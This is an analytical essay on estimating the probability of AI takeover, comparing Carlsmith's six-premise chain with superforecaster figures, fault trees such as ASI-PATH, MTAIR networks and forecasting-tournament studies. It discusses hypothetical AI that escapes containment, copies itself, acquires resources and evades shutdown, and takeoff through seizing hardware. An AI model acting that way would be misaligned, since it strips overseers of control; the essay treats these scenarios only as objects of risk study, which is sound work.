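The superforecasters' aggregate estimates were 80% for feasibility, 90% for incentives, 58% for alignment difficulty, 25% for a trillion dollars of damage, 5% for disempowerment and 40% for catastrophe. Their median probability that all six premises hold was 1%, compared with Carlsmith's 5%.

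Some forecasters were unsure what they were scoring. One of the AI experts gave two forecasts, depending on the definition of strategic awareness, and Carlsmith averaged them in the public spreadsheet. Definitions also matter for premise 1. The same project's forecasts were 40% for artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070 and 80% for APS systems. Carlsmith says these are compatible because the thresholds differ, but he leaves open whether the difference is large enough to explain the gap.

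### Where the gap opens

The superforecasters gave each of the first three premises a higher probability than Carlsmith did. Their medians for these multiply to about 42%, compared with about 21% for his estimates. For the last three premises, their medians multiply to 0.5%, compared with about 25% for his. The product of all six is 0.2% for the superforecasters and 5.1% for Carlsmith, a 25-fold gap.

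Each premise's contribution to that gap can be measured by the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the superforecasters' figure to Carlsmith's. A value of −1 means their figure is a tenth of his, and +1 means it is ten times his. Ratios multiply along the chain, so their logarithms add.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Ratio | Logarithm of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible | 65% | 80% | 1.23 | +0.09 |
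| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% | 1.13 | +0.05 |
| 3. Alignment harder | 40% | 58% | 1.45 | +0.16 |
| 4. $1 trillion damage | 65% | 25% | 0.38 | −0.41 |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 0.13 | −0.90 |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 0.42 | −0.38 |
| All six | 5.1% | 0.2% | 0.04 | −1.39 |

In log10 units, the last three premises contribute −1.69, more than the whole gap, and the first three offset part of this by contributing +0.30. Premise 5 alone contributes −0.90, an eightfold difference.

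Multiplying the superforecasters' medians for the first four premises gives a 10.4% chance that misaligned AI causes over $1 trillion of damage by 2070, close to Carlsmith's 13.5%. They disagree with him mostly about whether people would regain control afterwards.

Carlsmith regards premise 6, that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, as largely a matter of ethics, and is therefore less inclined to defer to forecasters on it. Without premise 6, the product is 5.4% for Carlsmith and 0.5% for the forecasters, which is still a tenfold gap in the probability that disempowerment happens.

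Better information about compute would do little to narrow the gap between Carlsmith and the superforecasters. If evidence from training runs made premise 1 certain and the other answers stayed the same, Carlsmith's product would rise to 7.9% and the superforecasters' to 0.26%, and the ratio between them would grow from 25 to 30. The superforecasters already find premise 1 more likely than he does, so their product would rise by a smaller proportion.

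Compute could still affect the later premises if scale influences how suddenly dangerous abilities appear. In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith said it seemed plausible that a model with 10^16 parameters (its adjustable numbers) would reason far better than one with 10^15. Developers might cross that gap quickly, leaving people little time to learn from smaller failures and making premise 5 more likely. But this is a conjecture about how fast abilities improve with scale, and knowing the size of any one model would not be enough to test it.

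### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, named the multiple-stage fallacy. He argues that people underestimate how much they would have to change their minds if the earlier, surprising stages had already come true. In a forum comment, he applied the label to Carlsmith's 5% and objected that it allowed only an 80% chance that anyone would try to build agentic AI. Other readers pointed out that premise 2 is the more demanding claim that there will be strong incentives to build APS systems, and Yudkowsky accepted the correction.

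Multiplying the stage probabilities is valid. The mistake is treating optional stages as necessary, or estimating a stage's probability without assuming the earlier ones happened, which counts the same doubt more than once.

Soares adds that people trying to look reasonably uncertain will put each stage near 50%. The overall probability for an argument with n stages then tends towards 1 in 2^n, which is about 1.5% for six stages and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two, and Soares suspects that the method largely determined it.

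The numbers only partly support this. If the number of stages determined the answer, Carlsmith's three-premise total should have been well above his six-premise total, but it was slightly below. This is a weak test, though, because he was already familiar with the six premises. Soares's total rose, as he predicted, from 69% with six premises to 77% with three, but the change is small compared with his disagreement with Carlsmith.

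His stronger argument is that if the first few stages of a scenario happen, a hidden common cause has probably made all the stages likely, so the later conditional probabilities should be much higher. He cites the forecaster Nate Silver's analysis of Donald Trump as an example of setting them too low.

Carlsmith agrees that this can happen. He says that if Trump's skill as a campaigner explains his success at every stage, that skill should be its own premise. For AI, he suggests that a very fast rise in capabilities or general incompetence in how societies respond could be a common cause. He sees no such link between the technical difficulty of alignment and either the arrival date of advanced AI or the quality of the response.

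Invited reviewers who gave one premise a higher probability tended to give the others higher probabilities too. In one calculation, leaving out the anonymous computer scientist and splitting up Soares's combined answers, 13 of the 15 correlations between pairs of premises are positive. This suggests that reviewers are generally optimistic or pessimistic across the whole list. The evidence is weak because there are so few reviewers, and it concerns how reviewers think, which may not match how the events themselves are connected.

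Soares also objects that Carlsmith treats survival as disjunctive, meaning that humanity survives if any one of his premises fails. Soares thinks survival needs many things to go right. He supposes, for illustration, that humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that takes the problem seriously and handles it competently. Someone who gave these 50%, 75% and 60% would put survival at 22.5%. Soares does not endorse those numbers. He wants forecasters to estimate each outcome from its own list of conditions and reconcile the results.

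Carlsmith replied that the result depends on whether survival requires all three conditions. If it does, the chance of survival is at most 22.5%. But humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or with a mediocre research culture and an easy problem. If, for illustration, survival is certain when all three conditions hold and has a 30% chance when at least one fails, the overall chance of survival is 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.3, or about 46%. The missing routes matter as much here as in Carlsmith's own chain, where they make the product a lower bound.

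Eli Lifland, the forecaster who gave 30%, compares the problem to a strategy board game. Good players ask which positions would put them on course to win, and he thinks forecasters should similarly ask how humanity could reach a lasting state in which nobody deploys a system that takes over. In his view, Carlsmith's framing leads readers to picture one AI or group of AIs and ask whether it takes over, so they neglect how many developers there may be and how many would have to be careful. If it is very hard to stop every new developer, he says, probabilities close to 100% may be right for some premises, even though they feel overconfident.

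Carlsmith granted that such a state is important and that his report could have stressed it more. He thought estimating the chance of a nearly ideal future would be too broad a task, because it would include human misuse of AI, mediocre outcomes and risks unrelated to AI. Lifland answered that even avoiding obvious catastrophes requires knowing which states would be stable. Lifland's objection seems more practical to me, because it concerns something the premises leave people to imagine for themselves.

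Carlsmith also defends splitting in general. Some claims need many things to happen, such as the prediction that somebody will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark eats them. Compressing such a claim into a single judgement would hide how unlikely it is. He thinks the skill is in working out how many separate uncertainties an argument has, and that three is close to the minimum for AI takeover. AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to solve it.

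### Testing the charge on the superforecasters

The superforecasters' medians for the individual premises multiply to 0.2%, but their median answer for all six together was 1%. The critics would predict a gap in this direction, but it does not prove them right, because the product of the medians can differ from the median answer for all six even when every forecaster is consistent.

Multiplying the median factors can give a different result from taking the median total, even when no forecaster has made a mistake. Suppose three forecasters each estimate an event's probability by multiplying two factors. Ann gives the factors 10% and 50%, for a total of 5%. Ben gives 50% and 10%, also for a total of 5%. Cara gives 10% to both, for a total of 1%. The median for each factor is 10%, so the product of the medians is 1%, but the median total is 5%. The two methods also differ by a factor of five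 in the Good Judgment results.

This happens because the forecaster with the median estimate for one premise may not have the median estimate for another. If the forecasters ranked in the same order on every premise, the product of the medians would equal the median of the products. The more their order changes between premises, the more the two can differ, and either can be larger.

So the fivefold difference has at least two possible causes, which can't be distinguished from the medians alone. Comparing each forecaster's product with their own direct estimate would be a test. The public spreadsheet has individual answers, but they come from the solo round, before the forecasters discussed the questions, while the 1% comes from the final round.

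The invited reviewers' answers allow that comparison person by person. Nine of them, not counting Soares, gave all six probabilities, and for eight of the nine the stated total is close to the product. The exception is Daniel Kokotajlo, whose answers multiply to 44% but who put the total at 65% and said he worried about the multiple-stage fallacy. Soares's direct figure is also above his six-premise product. The eight close matches are not strong evidence against the fallacy, because those reviewers may have calculated their totals by multiplying their answers, in which case any bias in the premises would carry over to the total.

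The choice of average also matters when opinions differ this much. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in a Future Fund essay contest, warns that "means are misleading" when conditional probabilities range over several orders of magnitude. A few very high products can dominate the mean. Taking the invited reviewers' stated totals at face value, the mean is about 17% and the median is just under 3%. Soares, Kokotajlo and Lifland account for most of the mean. Either figure alone would give readers little idea of what the twelve reviewers believed.

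Good Judgment also asked a broader question that doesn't depend on Carlsmith's premises. The superforecasters gave a 6% probability to an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, conditional on AGI arriving by 2070. Multiplying this by their 40% for AGI by 2070 gives roughly 2.4%, though the same caution about multiplying medians applies. That is more than double their 1% for Carlsmith's scenario. The broader question allows 130 more years for a catastrophe and has no requirement about incentives or a trillion dollars of damage. Quoting 1% as the superforecasters' estimate of AI risk would therefore leave out catastrophes after 2070 and any that don't fit Carlsmith's premises.

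Carlsmith moved a little towards the superforecasters. He reasoned that if higher numbers from them would have made him more confident in his view, lower numbers had to make him less confident. He did not move further because their written arguments had not persuaded him much, he was unsure how far their record on shorter-term questions carried over to a forecast for 2070, and he had already allowed for many thoughtful people being less worried than he was.

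Carlsmith also drew on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Astral Codex Ten's *the extinction tournament* describes the plan, which was for subject experts and superforecasters to debate in teams, with prizes for accuracy, until they converged on good predictions, but they did not converge in most categories of risk. Carlsmith took the tournament as further evidence that superforecasters give lower probabilities than he does, even after engaging with the arguments in some depth.

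A participant in the tournament disputed that last part, saying that barely any arguing took place, at least in their subgroup, and that the forecasters put in far less effort than readers tended to assume. This is one person's account, and it concerns a different exercise from the Good Judgment forecasters' reviews. Many of those reviews are public, so readers can judge how closely those forecasters engaged with Carlsmith's argument. Carlsmith cautions that this may not settle how much to trust their numbers, because their advantage may lie in how they weigh the considerations, which is harder to argue about than the considerations themselves.

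## Models that replace the single chain with a network of causes

Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed about the probabilities, but most accepted the same six premises in the same order. A single chain covers only one route to takeover, and Carlsmith named others, such as a misaligned system escaping from a laboratory. Either release or escape could be enough for a takeover, but multiplying their probabilities would give the chance that both happen, which is lower than the chance that at least one does.

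One cause can also affect several conditions. Cheaper chips, for example, could bring advanced AI sooner and help it improve faster once it existed. A chain still gives the right answer if its author accounts for chip prices when estimating each premise, but they are easy to forget because they aren't in the list of premises. Some researchers have therefore drawn the argument as a branching diagram, in which a shared cause can have its own node, with lines to the conditions it affects.

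### How a fault tree works

A fault tree starts with the outcome to avoid and works down to the events that could produce it. Logic gates join the levels of the tree. At an AND gate, the event above happens only if every event below it happens, while at an OR gate, one of them is enough. The first large-scale use of fault trees was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026).

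Suppose a hospital loses power if both the mains and its generator fail, and the generator fails if its tank is empty or its engine is broken. The tank has a 5% chance of being empty and the engine a 10% chance of being broken. If the two are independent, the generator works with probability 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855 and fails with probability 0.145. If the mains have a 10% chance of failing, the hospital loses power with probability 0.10 × 0.145, or about 1.5%. That figure would be far too low for a hospital beside a river, where one flood could cut the mains and ruin the engine (engineers call such an event a common cause).

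### ASI-PATH

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, applied the method to artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. Their model, ASI-PATH, covers scenarios in which people build a "seed AI" that creates successively more intelligent AIs by improving hardware or software, a process they call takeoff. Catastrophe follows if the resulting ASI gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world and uses that advantage destructively. They assign no probabilities because they thought rigorous figures would need much more research.

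Near the top of the tree, six conditions must all hold:

1. Takeoff to superintelligence is possible.
2. People create a seed AI.
3. Containment fails, so the ASI gains its advantage.
4. Human attempts to make its goals safe fail.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nobody deters the ASI from acting on unsafe goals.

Six conditions joined by AND gates form a chain, so the diagram changes little at this level. One important difference from Carlsmith's list is that Barrett and Baum assume, without endorsing the view, that an ASI's dominance over humanity is not in itself a catastrophe, whereas Carlsmith gives a 95% probability that permanent disempowerment would be one.

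An OR gate lower in the diagram joins three alternative ways people could create a seed AI: using a design that departs from the human brain, emulating a whole brain on a computer, or some other method. Brain emulation has an AND gate beneath it because it requires scanning a brain, translating the scan into digital form, and running a simulation. The diagram also has boxes for decisions that could reduce the risk, with a separate arrow to each route a decision affects. For example, a board that reviews risky research might have more influence over a large dedicated project than over an AI that emerged from networks already in use.

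Barrett and Baum describe the containment branch inconsistently. They write that containment fails if limits on takeoff fail "or" if containment of the finished superintelligence fails, but then explain that the superintelligence gains its decisive advantage if the seed AI takes off "and" nobody contains the result. The second reading fits their definition of containment better, since a contained superintelligence would have no decisive advantage. If each barrier had an independent 50% chance of failing, the chance of losing containment would be 25% under AND and 75% under OR.

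Hardware appears mainly in this branch. Barrett and Baum distinguish a hard takeoff, which is too fast for anyone to intervene, from a soft one, which leaves time to act. Each can happen in three ways, through more hardware, better hardware or better software, and the resulting six routes are the lowest boxes under the takeoff limits.

| Box that mentions hardware | What happens | Where the arrows lead |
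|---|---|---|
| Hard takeoff, hardware quantity | Plenty of hardware is already available, and the AI expands onto it rapidly | Takeoff limits, then containment |
| Hard takeoff, hardware quality | The AI rapidly develops faster hardware | Takeoff limits, then containment |
| Soft takeoff, hardware quantity | The AI gradually obtains more hardware | Takeoff limits, then containment |
| Soft takeoff, hardware quality | The AI gradually develops faster hardware | Takeoff limits, then containment |
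| Implementation failure | A coding error or hardware glitch spoils a safety measure | Human attempts to make goals safe |

The first row describes what researchers call a hardware overhang. Barrett and Baum mention a reason to doubt the third row. An AI able to gain access to more hardware than its designers intended could probably gain access to much of the world's hardware at once, which would cause a hard takeoff.

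Only the arrow in the last row leads directly to the safety of the AI's goals, and it represents a malfunction. A malfunction can happen on a small computer as well as a large one, so this arrow gives no reason to expect more compute to make alignment harder.

The other hardware boxes can affect goal safety indirectly, through the speed of takeoff. Barrett and Baum discuss training the AI towards safe goals while it improves, which requires a soft takeoff. If hardware makes the takeoff hard, there is no time for this training, and people must rely on whatever they built into the seed AI.

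Hardware also affects the risk through the date a seed AI is built. Barrett and Baum cite arguments that an earlier seed AI would probably take off more slowly, because hardware and programming tools would be less advanced. The slower takeoff would make it easier to contain, but researchers would have had less time to make its goals safe. An earlier date therefore lowers the probability of condition 3 and raises that of condition 4, and ASI-PATH has no numbers to show which effect is larger.

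Barrett and Baum are unsure how the parts of the goal-safety branch combine. They list four kinds of measure that designers could build into a seed AI: safe goals, goals that stay the same as it improves, openness to correction during takeoff, and a category for any other measures. They label the gate above these "AND/OR?" because one measure might be enough or all four might be necessary. Suppose each measure independently has a 50% chance of failing. If one working measure is enough, safety fails only when all four fail, with probability 0.5^4, or about 6%. If all four are necessary, safety fails with probability 1 − 0.5^4, or about 94%. Experts who agreed on each measure's chance of failing could therefore still differ by a factor of 15 on the chance that safety fails.

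### MTAIR

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) extended Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's diagram of the main disagreements about AI risk, using a literature review and conversations with experts. *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, the series of posts that presented a preliminary version, describes the aim of turning this diagram into software that can take probabilities. Each node in the software is a hypothesis or a point of disagreement, and the connections show how they affect one another. The final outputs are the likelihoods of various failure scenarios, according to the fourth post, *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*.

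The summary report *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes the main modules. One covers analogies and general prior beliefs about AI. Another covers the paths and enabling technologies that could lead to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), roughly AI that can do, or quickly learn to do, almost all the information-processing work that people do. A module on progress in capabilities deals with self-improvement and sudden jumps. Others examine learned optimization, the effect of safety research, and how people could lose control.

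Hardware first enters the model in the module on paths to HLMI. A method of building HLMI cannot succeed until some project can afford the computation it needs. Cheaper chips bring that date forward if computation is the limit, but they make little difference if the method still requires a new scientific idea.

Whether hardware or an idea is the last missing piece can also affect takeoff, meaning how quickly HLMI improves after it arrives. If hardware comes last, developers will probably reach HLMI with barely enough of it, and further progress will depend on getting more. If an idea comes last, chips may already be plentiful by the time someone finds it. Developers could then run many copies of the first successful system, or run it much faster, almost at once.

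The module on learned optimization covers most of the difficulty of alignment. It concerns whether training produces a system that searches for ways to achieve some objective. Theorists call such a system a mesa-optimizer, and its objective may differ from the one its developers trained it on. If advanced AI arrives earlier, safety researchers have less time to find a remedy, but training is no more likely to produce a mesa-optimizer. A fast takeoff leaves researchers less time to use a remedy once they have one.

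Hardware might also affect which path to advanced AI succeeds first. Abundant computation favours methods that rely on very large training runs. Learned optimization is a concern mainly for machine learning, while a brain emulation would pose other problems. Hardware would therefore affect alignment by influencing which kind of system people build. This would not show that, among systems of one kind, those trained with more compute are harder to align.

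### One hardware node, two factors

A Bayesian network can represent a shared cause directly. Each node is an uncertain claim, and an arrow from one node to another means the second depends on the first. Each node has a table that gives the claim's probability for each combination of states of the nodes that point to it.

In an illustrative network with three nodes, chips have a 50% chance of being cheap and a 50% chance of being expensive. Their price affects whether advanced AI arrives by some date. It also affects whether people lose control of that AI if it arrives, because cheap chips make a sudden takeoff easier.

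| | Cheap chips | Expensive chips |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of this price | 50% | 50% |
| Advanced AI arrives | 80% | 20% |
| People lose control, if it arrives | 60% | 20% |
| Both happen | 48% | 4% |

The overall probability is the average of 48% and 4%, which is 26%.

Now suppose a forecaster leaves out chip prices and uses two factors. Averaging over the two prices, they give advanced AI a 50% chance of arriving and loss of control a 40% chance. The product is 20%, which misses almost a quarter of the risk. They may believe that they used a conditional probability, since they pictured advanced AI as having arrived, but they still treated cheap and expensive chips as equally likely. If advanced AI has arrived, the chance that chips are cheap is 80%, which is the 40% chance of both cheap chips and advanced AI divided by 50%. The correct second factor is therefore 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20%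 = 52%, and 50% × 52% gives 26% again.

This is the hidden common cause that Soares had in mind when he objected to multiplying stages. Multiplying can also overstate the risk. Cheap chips might let developers build advanced AI early and gradually, with small failures to learn from, while expensive chips might mean that it arrives only through a sudden breakthrough. If the figures for losing control are swapped, to 20% with cheap chips and 60% with expensive ones, the two-factor product is still 20%, but the correct answer is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 14%. Correcting the product therefore requires knowing the direction of each effect as well as knowing that the two factors share a cause.

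The network also changes how much news about hardware should affect a forecaster's risk estimate. In the original version, learning that chips are cheap raises the risk from 26% to 48%. A forecaster who let the news affect only the arrival of advanced AI would get 80% × 40%, or 32%. However, this node represents chip prices worldwide, and a regulator who learns how many operations went into a single model has much narrower information.

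### Carlsmith's argument in Analytica

MTAIR also built a version of Carlsmith's argument in Analytica, a program for drawing and running models of this kind. This version still centers on the six premises, and a user can enter one probability for each. The main addition is that a distribution can replace each probability, to show how much expert opinion varies or how unsure one person is of their own number.

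The modellers built these distributions from the probabilities that Carlsmith's invited reviewers gave. They converted each probability p to its log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and fitted a bell curve to the results. Converting back keeps every value between 0 and 1. The program then randomly draws one value for each premise, multiplies the six values and repeats this many times.

With Carlsmith's numbers as the medians, the median total probability falls from 5% with no spread to about 0.75% as the spread grows. With the reviewers' medians and spread, half of the simulated totals are below 1% and a tenth are above 15%. Someone could conclude that admitting more uncertainty makes takeover look less likely.

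For example, suppose two independent factors are each equally likely to be 10% or 90%. Their product is then 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%, with equal probability. The median is 9%, well below the 25% that comes from multiplying two factors of 50%. The mean is still 25%, because the one high result offsets the three low ones. The mean is the fair betting price for anyone with these beliefs, and adding the spread has not changed it. In the Analytica model the mean does fall very slightly, because the modellers held the median of each distribution fixed instead of its mean.

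The apparent effect reverses if the same two factors are safeguards that must both work for humanity to survive. The probability of catastrophe is then 99%, 91%, 91% or 19%, with a median of 91% and a mean of 75%. Judged by the median, more uncertainty now seems to make the world more dangerous. The argument in Bates's essay that spreading out Carlsmith's probabilities lowers the risk depends on the middle of the distribution. The lower median in that essay helps describe how opinions are distributed, but it gives little reason to lower the probability used to make decisions.

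The model treats the premises as independent when it draws values. If x and y are two uncertain factors, the mean of their product is

E[xy] = E[x]E[y] + cov(x, y)

where E stands for the mean and the covariance, cov(x, y), is positive if high values of x tend to go with high values of y. The modellers acknowledge that the covariances are probably not zero, but they do not estimate them. This matters because the reviewers who gave one premise a high probability tended to give the others high probabilities too. In the small example, if both factors were always high together or low together, the product would be either 1% or 81%. Its mean would be 41% instead of 25%. The reviewers' answers are much less closely tied than that, so the example exaggerates the size of the error, but it suggests that independent draws make the mean too low.

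A user can also add arguments from comparison with other cases and decide how much weight to give them. Examples include how often past predictions of catastrophe came true and how well people have forecast the impact of new technologies. These arguments affect the final figure directly rather than through the six premises.

The program has no hardware node, so compute can enter only through the number a user types for the first premise, perhaps after consulting a forecast such as Cotra's. No arrow runs from that premise to alignment difficulty. A user who raised the first number because chips had become cheap would have to remember to reconsider the other five by hand, so the program does not prevent the mistake in the three-node example.

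Participants in a workshop on the model found another problem with the single chain. Premise 3 could be true even if some careful developers had aligned systems, which might help defend against misaligned ones. Anyone estimating premise 4 has to average over that world, one where early accidents had already provoked a strong response, and one where a dangerous system appeared without warning. Several participants wanted to split premise 3 into two questions, whether anybody builds a misaligned system and how hard it is to build an aligned one, so that the same scenario could include both careless and careful developers.

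### What these models still cannot do

Building a network by hand takes weeks. Meyer's 2025 thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, describes a system that uses language models to do it in minutes. The system turns a written argument into a structured outline of causes and effects, then adds the probabilities. Meyer tested it on several arguments, including Carlsmith's, and calls the extraction "imperfect" and its validation "preliminary". If the system becomes reliable, researchers could compare many authors' assumptions side by side. It would still recover only the connections an author wrote down, so a faithful extraction of Carlsmith's report would contain no arrow from training compute to alignment difficulty.

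Estimating the connections is harder than drawing them. Jackson and colleagues, who used a workshop of 22 experts, report that most current models assume their parameters are independent and that this assumption is rarely justified. An AI that is good at writing malicious software, for example, is probably also good at helping it escape detection. Five parameters have 10 pairs that might be correlated, Carlsmith's six premises have 15, and ten parameters have 45. Modelling the correlations explicitly adds more uncertain numbers, so the resulting estimate may be no more reliable.

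The tables in a Bayesian network grow even faster. A node with five yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of 32 combinations, and one with ten needs 1,024. For loss of control, almost all of these probabilities would be guesses. Workshop participants doubted that extra detail was worthwhile with so little evidence, since it could give a false sense of accuracy.

Standard Bayesian networks also cannot contain loops, in which a chain of arrows leads back to its starting point. Yet some of the most important relationships in a takeover could be loops. A system that obtained more computing power could become better at obtaining it, and a serious accident could lead to stricter rules that made the next accident less likely. Modellers can represent a loop by giving each node a separate copy for each period, so that this year's hardware affects next year's capabilities, but this adds many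 parameters. Most current models therefore describe a single moment, even though developers, attackers and regulators keep reacting to one another.

Modellers also have no agreed list of events to include. Cybersecurity researchers can use ATT&CK, MITRE's shared catalogue of attackers' techniques, but Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent for loss of control. They suggest building several models on different assumptions and looking for results the models share. Two models might give very different totals and still rank the same safeguards in the same order. A shared ranking could guide spending on prevention, but it would not be enough to set a legal threshold. A regulator would need something closer to an upper bound for that, and a model that leaves out some routes to disaster tends to give a lower bound.

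## Other ways forecasters have split the risk

Chains and trees divide a catastrophe into the conditions that would produce it. Forecasters can also divide its probability by any earlier event, even one that plays no part in causing it. If U is the catastrophe and C is something that will or will not happen by 2030, then

P(U) = P(C) × P(U given C) + P(not C) × P(U given not C)

The forecaster here adds the probabilities of two branches, one in which C happens and one in which it doesn't, so nobody has to decide which conditions are necessary. This is useful only if the forecaster would give catastrophe a different probability depending on whether C happened. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose 2022 tournament Carlsmith cited, has run two studies to find events for which those probabilities differ a lot.

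### Concerned and sceptical forecasters

The first study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), followed up the tournament, in which the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would change their minds, and it ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023 with 22 participants. The 11 in the "concerned" group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. The 11 in the "sceptical" group, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament.

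The participants argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each of them also had a video call with someone from the other group to summarise each other's views and look for questions that might resolve their disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The median concerned participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25% at the start and 20% at the end, while the median sceptic went from 0.10% to 0.12%. The most worried sceptic finished at 2% and the least worried concerned participant at 2.4%, so the two groups' estimates did not overlap. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to the attention that politicians and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, not to anything the sceptics had told them.

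The study defines existential catastrophe more narrowly than Carlsmith does. It requires extinction, or a collapse to fewer than a million people or less than $1 trillion of yearly output that lasts for a million years. A world where billions of people survived but were powerless would not count. One concerned participant lowered their estimate after coming to think a takeover without such a collapse was more likely. The sceptics also stressed how hard it would be to kill everybody. Their median rose to 1% for the question of whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, but the concerned group's was 32%, so the definition explains only part of the gap.

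Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding explains the rest of the disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's main arguments. But a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned position left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that survival requires many things to go right. Soares makes the same objection to Carlsmith's chain. The sceptics' own first argument was the opposite, that extinction requires many things to go wrong.

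### How much a question is worth

The researchers and participants came up with about 250 ideas for questions, nearly all about events by 2030. The researchers turned 33 into quick questions, which took each person about ten minutes, and four into questions that took about an hour. They ranked the 37 by value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to change their belief.

They measure changes of belief with logarithms, because a sceptic's move from 0.1% to 0.2% would otherwise hardly register. The following formula reproduces their published figures. For a change from probability q to probability p, the size of the change is

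D(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

with logarithms to base 10. The value of a question is the average size of the change, weighted by how likely the person thinks each answer is:

Value = P(C) × D(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U given not C), P(U))

In one example, Alice gives catastrophe a 20% chance and thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If that happens, her probability of catastrophe will rise to 28%, and if not, it will fall to 15.7%. The sizes of these changes are 0.00797 and 0.00267, so the question's value is 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267, or about 0.0045.

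That number is hard to interpret without knowing the most Alice could learn. An oracle that told her whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.2 × log(1/0.2) + 0.8 × log(1/0.8), or 0.217, and her question is worth 2.1% of that. The researchers report this percentage for every question because a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% has so little uncertainty to remove that the raw values of any question are always small for them.

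A question scores badly if its answer would not change the forecaster's estimate of the risk. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute, Eve thinks there is a 15% chance of a deadly cyberattack by 2030, but she would put the chance of catastrophe at 3% with or without one, so the question has no value to her. A question also scores badly if the answer that would change the estimate is very unlikely. If Alice gave self-copying AI a 1% chance instead of 35%, and would still move her estimate of catastrophe to 28% on seeing it, the question would lose more than 98% of its value.

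### Where compute came in the ranking

The table shows some of the questions, all about events by 2030, with the median share of the oracle's value for each group.

| Question | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 2.43% | 0.00% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% |
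| Corporate investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level or less | 0.67% | 0.01% |
| AI regulation | 0.44% | 0.02% |
| The median superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| A warning shot | 0.41% | 0.01% |
| An enforced international pause of at least six months | 0.27% | 0.00% |
| Progress in information technology | 0.14% | 0.00% |
| Fast gains in AI efficiency | 0.06% | 0.00% |
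| The US government requires testing before deployment | 0.00% | 0.00% |

None of the 37 question labels mentions training compute. The nearest items are investment, information technology and efficiency, which ranked eighth, 24th and 29th for the concerned group. The evaluation question ranked fourth. One question asked about the lowest price of computing power, and two sceptics warned that the subject was far outside their expertise.

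Hardware may still matter a lot to the risk despite these low scores, because the method rewards questions whose answers people cannot foresee. Someone who is already sure that chips will become cheaper learns nothing when it happens, even if cheap chips are their main reason to worry. The ranking is also rough, since each group had only 11 members and most questions got ten minutes of thought. Rosenberg and colleagues found that few positions in the ranking were robust, though those of the concerned group's leading questions were.

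The scores for regulation are also hard to interpret. The median concerned participant put the chance of catastrophe at 18% if the regulation in question passed and about 28% if it did not. That could mean that participants expected the rules to work, or that they thought such rules were more likely to pass in a world already taking the problem seriously. Most seem to have answered in the second way, treating the event as evidence about what the world was like. The median was 21% whether or not testing was required. This result is relevant to compute triggers, which often bring testing requirements, but the participants wrote too little about it to show whether they thought testing was useless or expected it anyway.

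The evaluation question was the best of those that both groups cared about. The median sceptic gave a positive answer a 1% chance, but would respond to one by raising their estimate of catastrophe tenfold, to 1%. A negative answer would reassure the concerned group, because AI would have progressed for several more years without such abilities appearing. Even so, the researchers calculate that learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between the median pair only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

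The sceptics' low starting estimates limited how much any question could be expected to change their forecasts. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance to their estimate ever rising above 1%, because that chance alone would put their current estimate above 0.1%. They can name events that would alarm them, such as two incidents in which AI kills large and growing numbers of people, but they must also think those events very unlikely. The median sceptic gave those two incidents a 0.25% chance.

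Both groups thought AI would probably become highly capable. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the concerned group's median was 88%. The groups differed on when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. They gave fairly similar chances, 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics, that AI would cause at least one very bad outcome within the next thousand years. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human wellbeing.

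### Questions drawn from interviews

In the second study, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee first estimated the chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. They then named events, usually at three successive dates, that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that estimate. The result was a small Bayesian network. Interviewees could win $1,000 if one of their ideas led to one of the most valuable questions.

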